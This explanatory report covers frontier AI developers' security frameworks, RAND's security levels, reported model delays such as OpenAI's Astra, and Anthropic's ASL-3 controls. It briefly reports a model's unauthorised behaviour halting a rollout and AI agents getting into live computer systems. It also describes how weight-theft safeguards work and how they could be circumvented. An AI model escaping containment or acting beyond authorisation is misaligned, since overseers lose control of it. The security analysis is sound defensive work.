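# Frontier AI developers' record of delaying training or launches until security was ready

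## What security readiness means and what counts as a delay

Since 2023, several frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have promised to hold a model back when their security is not good enough for what it can do. None publicly reported slowing a model's development over security until August 2026, when OpenAI halted parts of its work on a model called Astra. More delays and pauses have followed at OpenAI and Anthropic, for differing reasons.

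Reporters judged Astra to be the first such delay because they knew of no earlier one. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, stated this without qualification, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* said it "could be" the first time. Developers may have delayed models without announcing it, so the claim covers only publicly reported delays. Both articles describe OpenAI slowing a model because of the harm it might do to other people's computers, but "security" can also mean protecting the model itself from theft.

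### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it learned in training. They cost far more to produce than to run. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens (word pieces), or about 750 words, from a finished model cost less than half a cent. Someone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training. Apart from computers to run them on, the thief needs only the architecture (the layout of the network that the numbers fill), and RAND thought a thief might be able to work that out from the weights.

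Many of a developer's safeguards are outside the model. When a customer sends a request to the developer's servers, a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous content) may block it, software may log it, and staff can close the account. These safeguards don't apply to a stolen copy, which runs on the thief's machines. Other safeguards, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests, are in the weights. A stolen copy includes these, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says an adversary who holds the weights could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that such people also face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressure that gives a company reason to be careful.

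The same work found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND had already counted one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. The lack of a known theft is also weak evidence that none has happened, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

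### Three things that "security" covers

Developers use "security" for at least three kinds of protection. Weight security keeps outsiders and insiders from copying the model's weights. Containment keeps the model from reaching systems it isn't authorised to access while the developer trains, tests or uses it. Misuse safeguards, such as refusals, classifiers and limits on who gets access, keep customers from getting harmful help from the model.

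A company can be good at one of these and poor at another. Encrypting the weights doesn't secure a test environment that somebody left connected to the internet, a mistake Anthropic disclosed in its 2026 share filing, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The three overlap in places, since a sealed network keeps thieves out and also contains the model. The safeguards on a developer's own service don't apply to a stolen model, so a company that tightens only its classifiers protects only that service.

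Press reports often mix up the meanings of "security". In May 2025, CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk* used "security measures" in its headline for controls that the article described as limits on misuse for weapons. Paganini's list of the controls that OpenAI announced for Astra put stronger encryption of the weights alongside isolated test environments and restricted access to tools. NDTV's article on Anthropic opened with a sentence that mentioned both a training hold "over security concerns" and AI agents that had got into live computer systems. In its filing, Anthropic tied the hold to theft of weights and intellectual property, and the escapes were a separate matter, but a hurried reader would think they caused the hold.

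Alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, is often mentioned alongside security, but it is none of the three. OpenAI stopped the rollout of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because of unauthorised behaviour by the model, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That is primarily an alignment problem, though poor containment would make it worse. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists monitoring, alignment and containment together as the safeguards the company needed to strengthen, so outsiders can only guess how much each one mattered.

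Protecting know-how is closely related to protecting weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the thinking about weight security to the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. A person can reveal some of this knowledge in a brief conversation, so a developer may lose it even if its weights are well guarded.

### Four steps a developer can hold back

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, mainly by predicting what comes next in a text. In reinforcement learning (RL) training, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for actions that work, and its weights shift so that it repeats them. The tasks run inside "environments". For a hacking exercise, the environment might be a small network of computers for the model to break into.

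A developer can hold back at four points:

- starting a training run;
- continuing a run that is already under way;
- internal use, by its own staff or by automated agents working for them;
- release to customers.

It matters which kind of security the developer means, because the risks begin at different points. The weights become worth stealing during training, long before customers use the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, makes the same point about trained models not yet in use, and concludes that approval before training could protect against such theft. Containment starts to matter once the model can act, during RL training and testing. Customers can misuse the model only after the developer gives them access to it.

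Postponing a launch directly addresses weak misuse safeguards but does little about weak security for the model's weights, which stay on the developer's servers, exposed to mostly the same thieves. The delay does help a little, because serving customers usually means putting copies of the weights on machines that face the internet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguished the two stages when it placed Astra at Critical, the higher of two danger thresholds in the company's framework, and said the model would need stronger safeguards "during development and before release".

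Strictly, a delay means that a planned step begins later than planned, and a pause means that work already under way stops. Few people keep to this distinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that his company had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) called this a pause in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and NDTV's headline called it a halt. The distinction matters for security because a paused run leaves partly trained weights that the developer must keep guarding, while a postponed run has not yet produced any weights to steal.

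### RAND's five Security Levels

How secure model weights need to be depends on who might try to steal them. The usual standard is *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), the RAND report that supplied the cost figures. They interviewed 32 experts, including staff of frontier developers and government security personnel, and sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each Security Level, from SL1 to SL5, is defined by the class of attacker that a system at that level should stop.

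| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers taking opportunities as they come | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
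| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND words its highest security level more cautiously than the others. A system at one of the lower four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, while at SL5 someone "could plausibly" claim that it does. The requirements also grow quickly, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each level includes everything below it. Strong security in one place does not make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one route. Even SL2 requires developers to keep weights on servers and off personal devices. Yet in a talk titled *Security*, which the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI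 put online after the RAND report came out, the speaker said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

RAND judged in 2024 that frontier developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they prioritised them. These included cutting the number of people with access to the weights, keeping fewer copies, and hiring outside teams to attack the system. It judged SL5 "currently not possible". The critical measures against the most capable states might take about five years to develop and put in place, since they include isolated networks for training and hardware that nobody yet makes. Nevo has since laid out a national programme to speed this up, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, and IFP, the think tank that published it, wants the White House to coordinate the work over two to three years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*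 (2026) cites, among other sources, American government rules for classified facilities and shielded enclosures.

By these estimates, a developer can use a delay of a few weeks to finish security work it has already begun, but not to move from SL3 to SL5.

RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower levels but split over the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also declined to specify which models need which level. Developers make that choice themselves, and several have published theirs in safety frameworks since 2023. Security readiness therefore means that a developer's security meets the standard the developer itself has judged necessary for the model's capabilities. One company's standard may be much lower than another's, and a company that sets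 a low standard may never have to delay.

### Four tests for a security delay

Launches slip constantly, and a company with a late product has every reason to give a flattering explanation. Four questions help to tell a security delay from the rest:

1. Did the developer name security as the reason?
2. Did it hold back a definite step?
3. Did it hold that step until security improved?
4. Can anyone outside the company confirm it?

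A reporter's inference does not count as evidence that a developer delayed for security reasons, and a general phrase about safety counts for little. The evidence is much stronger if the developer makes clear which of the three kinds of security it means.

A developer can say it slowed down for security without identifying what it delayed. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. His statement did not make clear which training run or launch would otherwise have come sooner. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the same week, was more specific. It said the company had paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new controls, but not which activities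 or how many.

A delay lasts until security is ready only if progress on security determines when it ends. If it ends on a fixed date regardless of progress, it is a schedule change, even if the developer gives security as the reason. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Amodei said Anthropic would extend its delay beyond January if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, which makes January a review date.

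Outside confirmation is the hardest to get. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that if Anthropic were using the delay as cover, somebody would blow the whistle. Neither had evidence. Third-party statements can also confirm less than they seem to. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra's release, but this shows little more than that OpenAI told the government so.

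A hypothetical example illustrates the tests: a company called Larkfield plans to launch a model on 3 March but launches it on 24 March.

Suppose that on launch day Larkfield says it took extra time "to get everything right, including safety and security". This is ordinary slippage, despite the mention of security. A definite step, the release, was delayed, but security is one item in a vague list, Larkfield never said what had to improve, and nobody outside the company can check the claim.

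Suppose Larkfield announces on 1 March that 400 employees can copy the weights, that it will not launch until fewer than 40 can, and that an outside firm will verify the number. If the firm publishes its findings on 22 March and Larkfield launches two days later, Larkfield meets every criterion.

In the difficult case between these, Larkfield makes the same announcement but hires no outside firm, and the computers it needs to serve customers would not have arrived before 24 March anyway. It has named security as the reason, held back a definite step, and set and met a condition, but the hold has delayed nothing. Only someone who has seen the company's planning could tell. This should be classed as a claimed security delay, and how far to believe the claim depends on how far one trusts Larkfield.

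Even in the version with the outside firm, Larkfield delayed the wrong step. From the day training finished until the company cut their access, 400 people could have stolen the weights, and whether customers could use the model had almost no effect on that risk. If Larkfield had counted those people before it started the training run, and postponed the run, there would have been no weights to steal.

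## The security conditions developers wrote for themselves, 2023 to April 2025

OpenAI held back two well-known models before any developer had published rules about when to do so, and security against theft played no visible part in either case. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but released only a much smaller version, citing fears of malicious uses such as fake news and impersonation. Larger versions followed in stages, and OpenAI released the full model that November. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and reached customers in March 2023. OpenAI spent much of the intervening months testing the model, with help from more than 50 outside experts, and training it to refuse dangerous requests. In GPT-4's system card, which describes the model's risks and tests, OpenAI said it had asked forecasters what would ease the race between developers.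 One of their suggestions was to wait another six months, which OpenAI did not do. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4 was late, because OpenAI had announced no earlier date.

Anthropic published the first formal rules in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. How tightly a rule binds a developer depends on which capability triggers it, what level of security it requires, which step must stop if security falls short, who judges whether it does, and when the developer may go ahead anyway.

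### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy's graded safety levels were modeled on the American rules for handling dangerous germs. AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) covered the models of the day, including Claude 2, and ASL-3 was the next level up. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could scale faster than it could follow the safety procedures. Scaling meant making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

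A model reached ASL-3 if it either substantially raised the risk of a deliberately caused catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running. Anthropic defined those early signs as passing at least half of a set of test tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. It ignored a model's trained refusals when judging whether the model had reached ASL-3, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly train them away for less than 1% of the original training cost.

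Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have to harden its security until "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and states could do so only at significant expense. It called these protections "containment measures". The term also covered preventing a model from escaping, but Anthropic thought escape unlikely at ASL-3, and the measures at that level were mostly about guarding the weights. Separate safeguards against misuse had to be ready before anyone inside or outside the company used the model.

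The pledge relied on catching a model before it became dangerous. Anthropic would test for ASL-3 abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computation. It aimed for the tests to trigger at a sixfold margin in effective compute below the level that concerned it. If a model barely passed as safe at one test, the next would come at four times the effective compute, and the danger would begin at about six times. When the second test triggered, effective compute could still grow by about half before the model became dangerous.

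If a test was triggered before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, the company would write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the containment measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights and call in its chief executive, its head of information security and others to consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep using the older models.

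A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, had to make sure Anthropic kept these commitments and report any shortfall every quarter. The officer reported to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The one stated exception was that Anthropic might loosen the restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic explicitly said it would not count other companies' language models when judging how much risk its own added, because a rival releasing a dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to do the same.

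### What Anthropic changed in October 2024

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in force from 15 October, kept the outline of the promise but changed most of its terms. One trigger was now the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or to speed up AI progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. The self-copying abilities that would have triggered ASL-3 in 2023 became a checkpoint that prompted more testing.

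Under this version, hacking ability alone did not trigger a fixed security requirement, however strong it was. Anthropic put it on a list for "ongoing assessment", although the abilities on that list included discovering chains of zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about).

The ASL-3 Security Standard now listed the thieves it had to stop: activist and criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes using broad, untargeted techniques. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop roughly the same groups. Anthropic expected to need between 5% and 10% of its staff on security and related work to meet the standard. The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or insiders compromised by a sophisticated state. In 2023,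 Anthropic had at least promised that states would have to spend heavily to steal from it.

Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. This makes sense if the state that steals the weights is also the one that uses them, but less sense if that state sells the weights, leaks them, or loses them to somebody weaker, because the recipients may be those whom the model would help most.

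The 2023 tests were meant to stop a model before it became dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic allowed that it might have a model that needed ASL-3 before its ASL-3 security was ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could then approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on a purpose-built isolated network. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would delete the weights, though it expected this to be rare.

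The promise to pause training now applied to models that came after the one that needed ASL-3 security. Anthropic would monitor a new model during pretraining and, if it became as capable as that earlier model, pause training until ASL-3 security was in place. Training could then continue without misuse safeguards, which were not required until people used the model.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer also judged whether the company had met the standard. They had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead, but the policy did not require either body to agree.

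In a footnote, Anthropic allowed an exception it had ruled out in 2023. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would by then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, took effect on 31 March and was in force at the end of April.

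### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared on 18 December, three months after Anthropic's policy. OpenAI would score each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It would do this twice, without safeguards and then with them. The safeguards, which OpenAI called "mitigations", included refusals, limits on access, and measures against theft.

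Three rules followed from the scores:

- If a model scored High or above without its safeguards, OpenAI would harden its security against theft by the time the model got there.
- It would release only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place.
- It would continue developing only models that scored High or below with safeguards in place.

OpenAI's security rule set no outside standard and named no class of attacker, and the company's own security team would choose and assess the measures. The rule rightly used the score without safeguards to decide when to harden security, but unlike Anthropic's, it did not make any step wait for the hardening. Only OpenAI's other two rules could require a stop, and they used the score with safeguards. A model that refuses dangerous requests gets a lower score, even though a thief could remove the refusals. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI called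 the practice of repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed" and dropped it.

OpenAI included an imagined case that looks much less hypothetical now. A new prompting technique leads its staff to forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, when it finishes training. OpenAI then stops training and developing the model until safeguards can lower the score to High, and strengthens its security against every new kind of thief the model would attract. An outside auditor checks the result, if OpenAI can find a qualified one. The only stated exception to the ban on development was work that made the model safer. OpenAI included no clause about rivals, though it described pausing as "the last resort".

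OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, cut the scale to two thresholds and the risk areas to three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is rated High if it significantly amplifies an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

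In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. The Critical threshold was lower than the one OpenAI had set in 2023, when finding zero-days counted as Critical only if the model could do it "across all software projects".

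OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model to customers. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before large-scale use inside the company. Security controls must meet a "High standard" during development, but OpenAI does not say that it would stop development if they fell short. Weak security could still delay a launch, because the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews the security controls when it recommends whether to go ahead.

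For a Critical model, OpenAI's cybersecurity rule is to "halt further development" until "we have specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The rules for the other two areas use almost the same words. All three apply whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

Read narrowly, the word "specified" lets OpenAI resume development once it has written a Critical standard, whether or not it meets that standard. But the company also requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, which means they have to be working. Taken together, the passages require OpenAI to write the standard first and then meet it. In April 2025 it had not yet written the standard. It said that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

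If tests put a model at the High threshold halfway through its training, OpenAI can finish training it and keep improving it as long as the weights are properly guarded, but at the Critical threshold OpenAI must stop work on it immediately.

The High standard lists practices that most large technology companies would recognise, including layered defences, strict limits on access, review of important changes by more than one person, round-the-clock monitoring, and regular audits by outside firms. OpenAI cites general information security standards but does not say which attackers the controls should defeat, so an outsider cannot confidently place them on RAND's scale.

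OpenAI's leadership, the chief executive or a delegate, makes the final decision in both versions of the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and leadership can act without it. The board can reverse leadership's decisions. In 2025 OpenAI also added a clause about less careful rivals.

### Google DeepMind's recommendations

Google DeepMind announced its pilot *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). For autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, the framework defined Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the points at which a model poses a heightened risk without extra protection. If tests showed a model nearing a CCL before the protections were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols such as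 more precise tests.

The pilot described five security levels but did not match them to the CCLs. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made this its main complaint and also noted that the company often wrote "aim" but never "commit". The criticism fairly described the text, though the company called the framework exploratory and hoped to have it fully working by early 2025.

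Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 4 February, used RAND's scale to fill that gap. It recommended security broadly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could substantially speed up AI development, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of an AI research team at Google. The company was referring to RAND's general principles and did not promise to adopt the specific measures RAND listed for each level.

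Google DeepMind (2025) called these levels recommendations when it announced the new version. In the framework itself, the company argued that some protections do society little good unless every developer of such models adopts them, so its own adoption might depend on what others did. Its firmest requirement was that a model that had reached a CCL for misuse could not be generally released until one of the company's governance bodies had accepted the written argument that the model was safe.

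For models that help with weapons, Google DeepMind recommended SL2, a lower level of security than Anthropic required. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was meant to protect against organised criminals, whom RAND does not expect SL2 to stop. Two models equally useful to a would-be bioterrorist could therefore have different security standards, depending on which company developed them.

### The answers side by side

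The table leaves out Google DeepMind's pilot, which had not yet matched security levels to capabilities.

| Framework | Trigger | Security standard | What stops | Who decides | Ways to proceed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Substantially greater risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-copying | Non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights; states only at significant expense | Training, before the model reaches ASL-3 | Responsible Scaling Officer oversees; chief executive and head of security consider deleting weights | Extreme emergency, after consulting governments; rivals' models are no excuse |
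| OpenAI, December 2023 | High or Critical in any of four areas, scored without safeguards | Hardening against theft, assessed by OpenAI's own security team | Release above Medium and development above High, scored with safeguards; no stop for security alone | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | Work that makes the model safer; no clause on rivals |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Serious help with weapons of mass destruction, or automated AI research | ASL-3: protection against most attackers, excluding states that target Anthropic | Release, and training of equally or more capable models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust informed | Interim measures with equal assurance; lower safeguards if a rival lacks them |
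| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A Critical Capability Level | SL2 to SL4, recommended | General release, where the risk is misuse | Google's internal governance bodies | Adoption may depend on other developers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical in any of three areas | High: a list of controls; Critical: not yet written | High: release; Critical: all further development | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | Lower safeguards if a rival lacks them, on three conditions |

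Only Anthropic had tied a halt in training directly to a described standard of weight security. OpenAI's halt at Critical was broader, covering all further development, but in April 2025 no standard existed that would have allowed development to resume.

### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI had promised less about security. Both were among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model evaluator METR, counts four more signatories since. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds that each company would set for itself. Meta published its own framework in February 2025. It would not release a model that it rated High for cyber or weapons risk, and would limit access to a core research team.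 If it rated a model Critical, it would stop development and protect the model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta had also been publishing the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so protection against theft mattered only for the models it kept back. xAI, Elon Musk's company, published a draft the same month. It aimed for security that would stop a motivated non-state thief, but covered only future models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. At the end of April 2025, xAI had no published security condition for any of its existing models.

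### When rivals are less careful

By April 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all allowed themselves to relax their security conditions if other developers were careless. The argument is that holding back a model prevents little harm if a rival's equally dangerous model is already available without protection. This is fairly persuasive for theft, because a thief who wants a dangerous model will target whichever developer guards one worst. But every company can make this argument about some other company, and a developer rarely knows how good a competitor's security is. In 2023 Anthropic had excluded rivals' models from consideration to avoid this "race to the bottom".

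OpenAI kept the clause but attached conditions. It can lower its safeguards only after it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released, or at least built, a High or Critical model without comparable protections. Lowering them must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce the change, and its safeguards must stay "more protective than the other AI developer". The last condition is easy to meet if the rival has almost no protection, so most of the restraint comes from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI judges for itself. Anthropic's 2024 footnote does not require its safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's, and it applies even if a competitor is only about to cross the threshold. Google DeepMind's condition is the loosest of the three because it does not require any rival to have built anything dangerous.

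A developer can also rewrite a condition before it applies. Anthropic's board must approve such a change after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new text before it takes effect. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy up to July 2026, including one that took effect in May 2025, just before the first launch under ASL-3, and a complete rewrite in February 2026.

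## May 2025: Anthropic activates ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its ASL-3 security and deployment standards, the first time it had applied them to a release. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed under the ASL-2 standards. Anthropic said in the models' system card that its testing had informed both decisions.

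### Acting on "cannot rule out"

The threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic judged how much a model helps a novice by comparing what the novice could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023, given money and up to a year. It had not established that Opus 4 gave enough help to cross the threshold.

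Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the evidence that worried the company. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on proxy tasks for weapons work, such as planning how to acquire a virus. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4 said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) also covers virology questions and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

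All of this evidence is indirect, because testers cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon. They measure parts of the work and estimate the rest. A model can score well on those parts and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

In such situations, Anthropic's policy requires the company to make a case that the model is far enough below the threshold. If it can't, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which means applying ASL-3 and checking that the model does not also need ASL-4. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that this period of uncertainty might be long, and that a model might never come demonstrably close to the threshold during it.

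Suppose evaluators think there is a one in five chance that a model has crossed the capability threshold. If ASL-3 required a finding that it had, the model would stay under ASL-2. Anthropic's rule puts it under ASL-3, because a one in five chance is too high to dismiss. The rule is cautious because missing protections could contribute to a mass killing, while unneeded ones cost the developer money and annoy some legitimate users.

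So "cannot rule out" describes the state of Anthropic's evidence and does not measure how dangerous Opus 4 was. Anthropic also said it was still evaluating the model and might return it to ASL-2.

The rule still leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion, because the policy does not say how sure the company must be before it rules a danger out. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could really rule the danger out for Sonnet 4, since models already did better than expert virologists on some of the best available tests (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). He thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed the threshold, and that their developers had much weaker protections.

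Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, presents the decision as voluntary. It says the company "proactively decided" to launch under ASL-3, and that its policy allows a higher standard even when it is not sure a model needs one. This fairly describes the preparation. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic chose to prepare the stronger protections for its next most advanced model whether or not that model needed them, partly to start finding faults in the protections. But once it had tested Opus 4 and could not show that the model was safely below the threshold, its policy required ASL-3. If the protections had not been ready, Anthropic would have had to find interim measures that gave equal assurance or keep the model off the market.

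### What a thief would have to get past

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3 and grouped the threats into six types. Four are ways in: through employees' devices, through the software and suppliers that Anthropic depends on, through its offices, and through its cloud systems. The fifth is gaining wider access once inside, and the sixth is getting the data out.

Intruders often start with an employee's laptop. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on company machines (binary allowlisting) and uses software to monitor them for suspicious behaviour. Together these controls block less sophisticated malware. They would not stop someone who logs in with a stolen password and uses ordinary approved tools, so staff also need a physical security key to sign in.

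A more skilled intruder might hide malicious code in Anthropic's own code or in a software library it uses. The company therefore scans outside packages, requires extra reviewers for some changes, and requires a cryptographic signature on every change to its most sensitive code, so that nobody can submit a change under another person's name. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, which saves time but makes Claude part of the system that protects Anthropic's models.

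Anthropic guards against burglars and spies with layered office security, rules for guests, and secure destruction of old storage devices. In the cloud, it segments its networks to contain break-ins, encrypts data, and limits where staff can store model weights.

Anthropic protects the model weights with two-party control. An employee who needs access must use a physical key, give a reason, and get a second person to approve the request when it is made. The permission then expires automatically. A criminal who takes over one engineer's account can't simply copy the weights, because a colleague has to approve access first. The control also leaves fewer people with standing access, so the security team has less activity to watch. It is weaker against a malicious engineer who gives a plausible reason, because the colleague can't see the real motive.

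Throughout, Anthropic collects logs centrally, raises automatic alerts and sets traps. Its earlier ASL-3 plans included fake model weights, which employees would have no legitimate reason to open.

### Why a slow connection protects a large file

Anthropic considered egress bandwidth controls more unusual than its other security controls. They limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model weights, and they work because the weights are far larger than the model's answers.

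Anthropic publishes neither the size of its models nor its limits, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each two bytes long. The file is then two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a fast connection of 10 billion bits a second would take 16 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

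A thief might also compress the weights first by storing each number less precisely. Using half a byte per number shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Compressed copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion bits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 million bits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 million bits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

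Customers would hardly notice the lowest limit, 10 million bits a second, if few of them were using the service. An answer of about 750 words is around 36,000 bits, so that limit allows nearly 280 answers every second.

The limit only slows a theft, which helps only if someone notices it in time. If the security team needs three days to spot unusual traffic, the lowest limit in the table keeps the thief from getting even the compressed copy, since only about two-thirds of the file has been copied by then. At 100 million bits a second, the thief finishes taking the full copy more than a day before the team notices.

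A developer with many customers keeps copies of the same weights in several places to serve them. A thief who has broken into ten of these sites can take a different tenth of the weights from each. At 10 million bits a second per site, stealing a full copy then takes under two days instead of 18.5, which is one practical reason for RAND's advice to keep fewer copies. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from walking out with the weights on a disk, so it has to be combined with the office controls.

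Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary". It expected them to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. Installing the limits had already helped the company by requiring it to work out where data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

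### How finished the protections were

At launch, about 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range that the company had said ASL-3 would require. Outside auditors had reviewed the company's initial design for the controls and suggested improvements. ASL-3 requires only plans to audit the security programme, so Anthropic could meet the standard before anyone independent had tested the finished controls.

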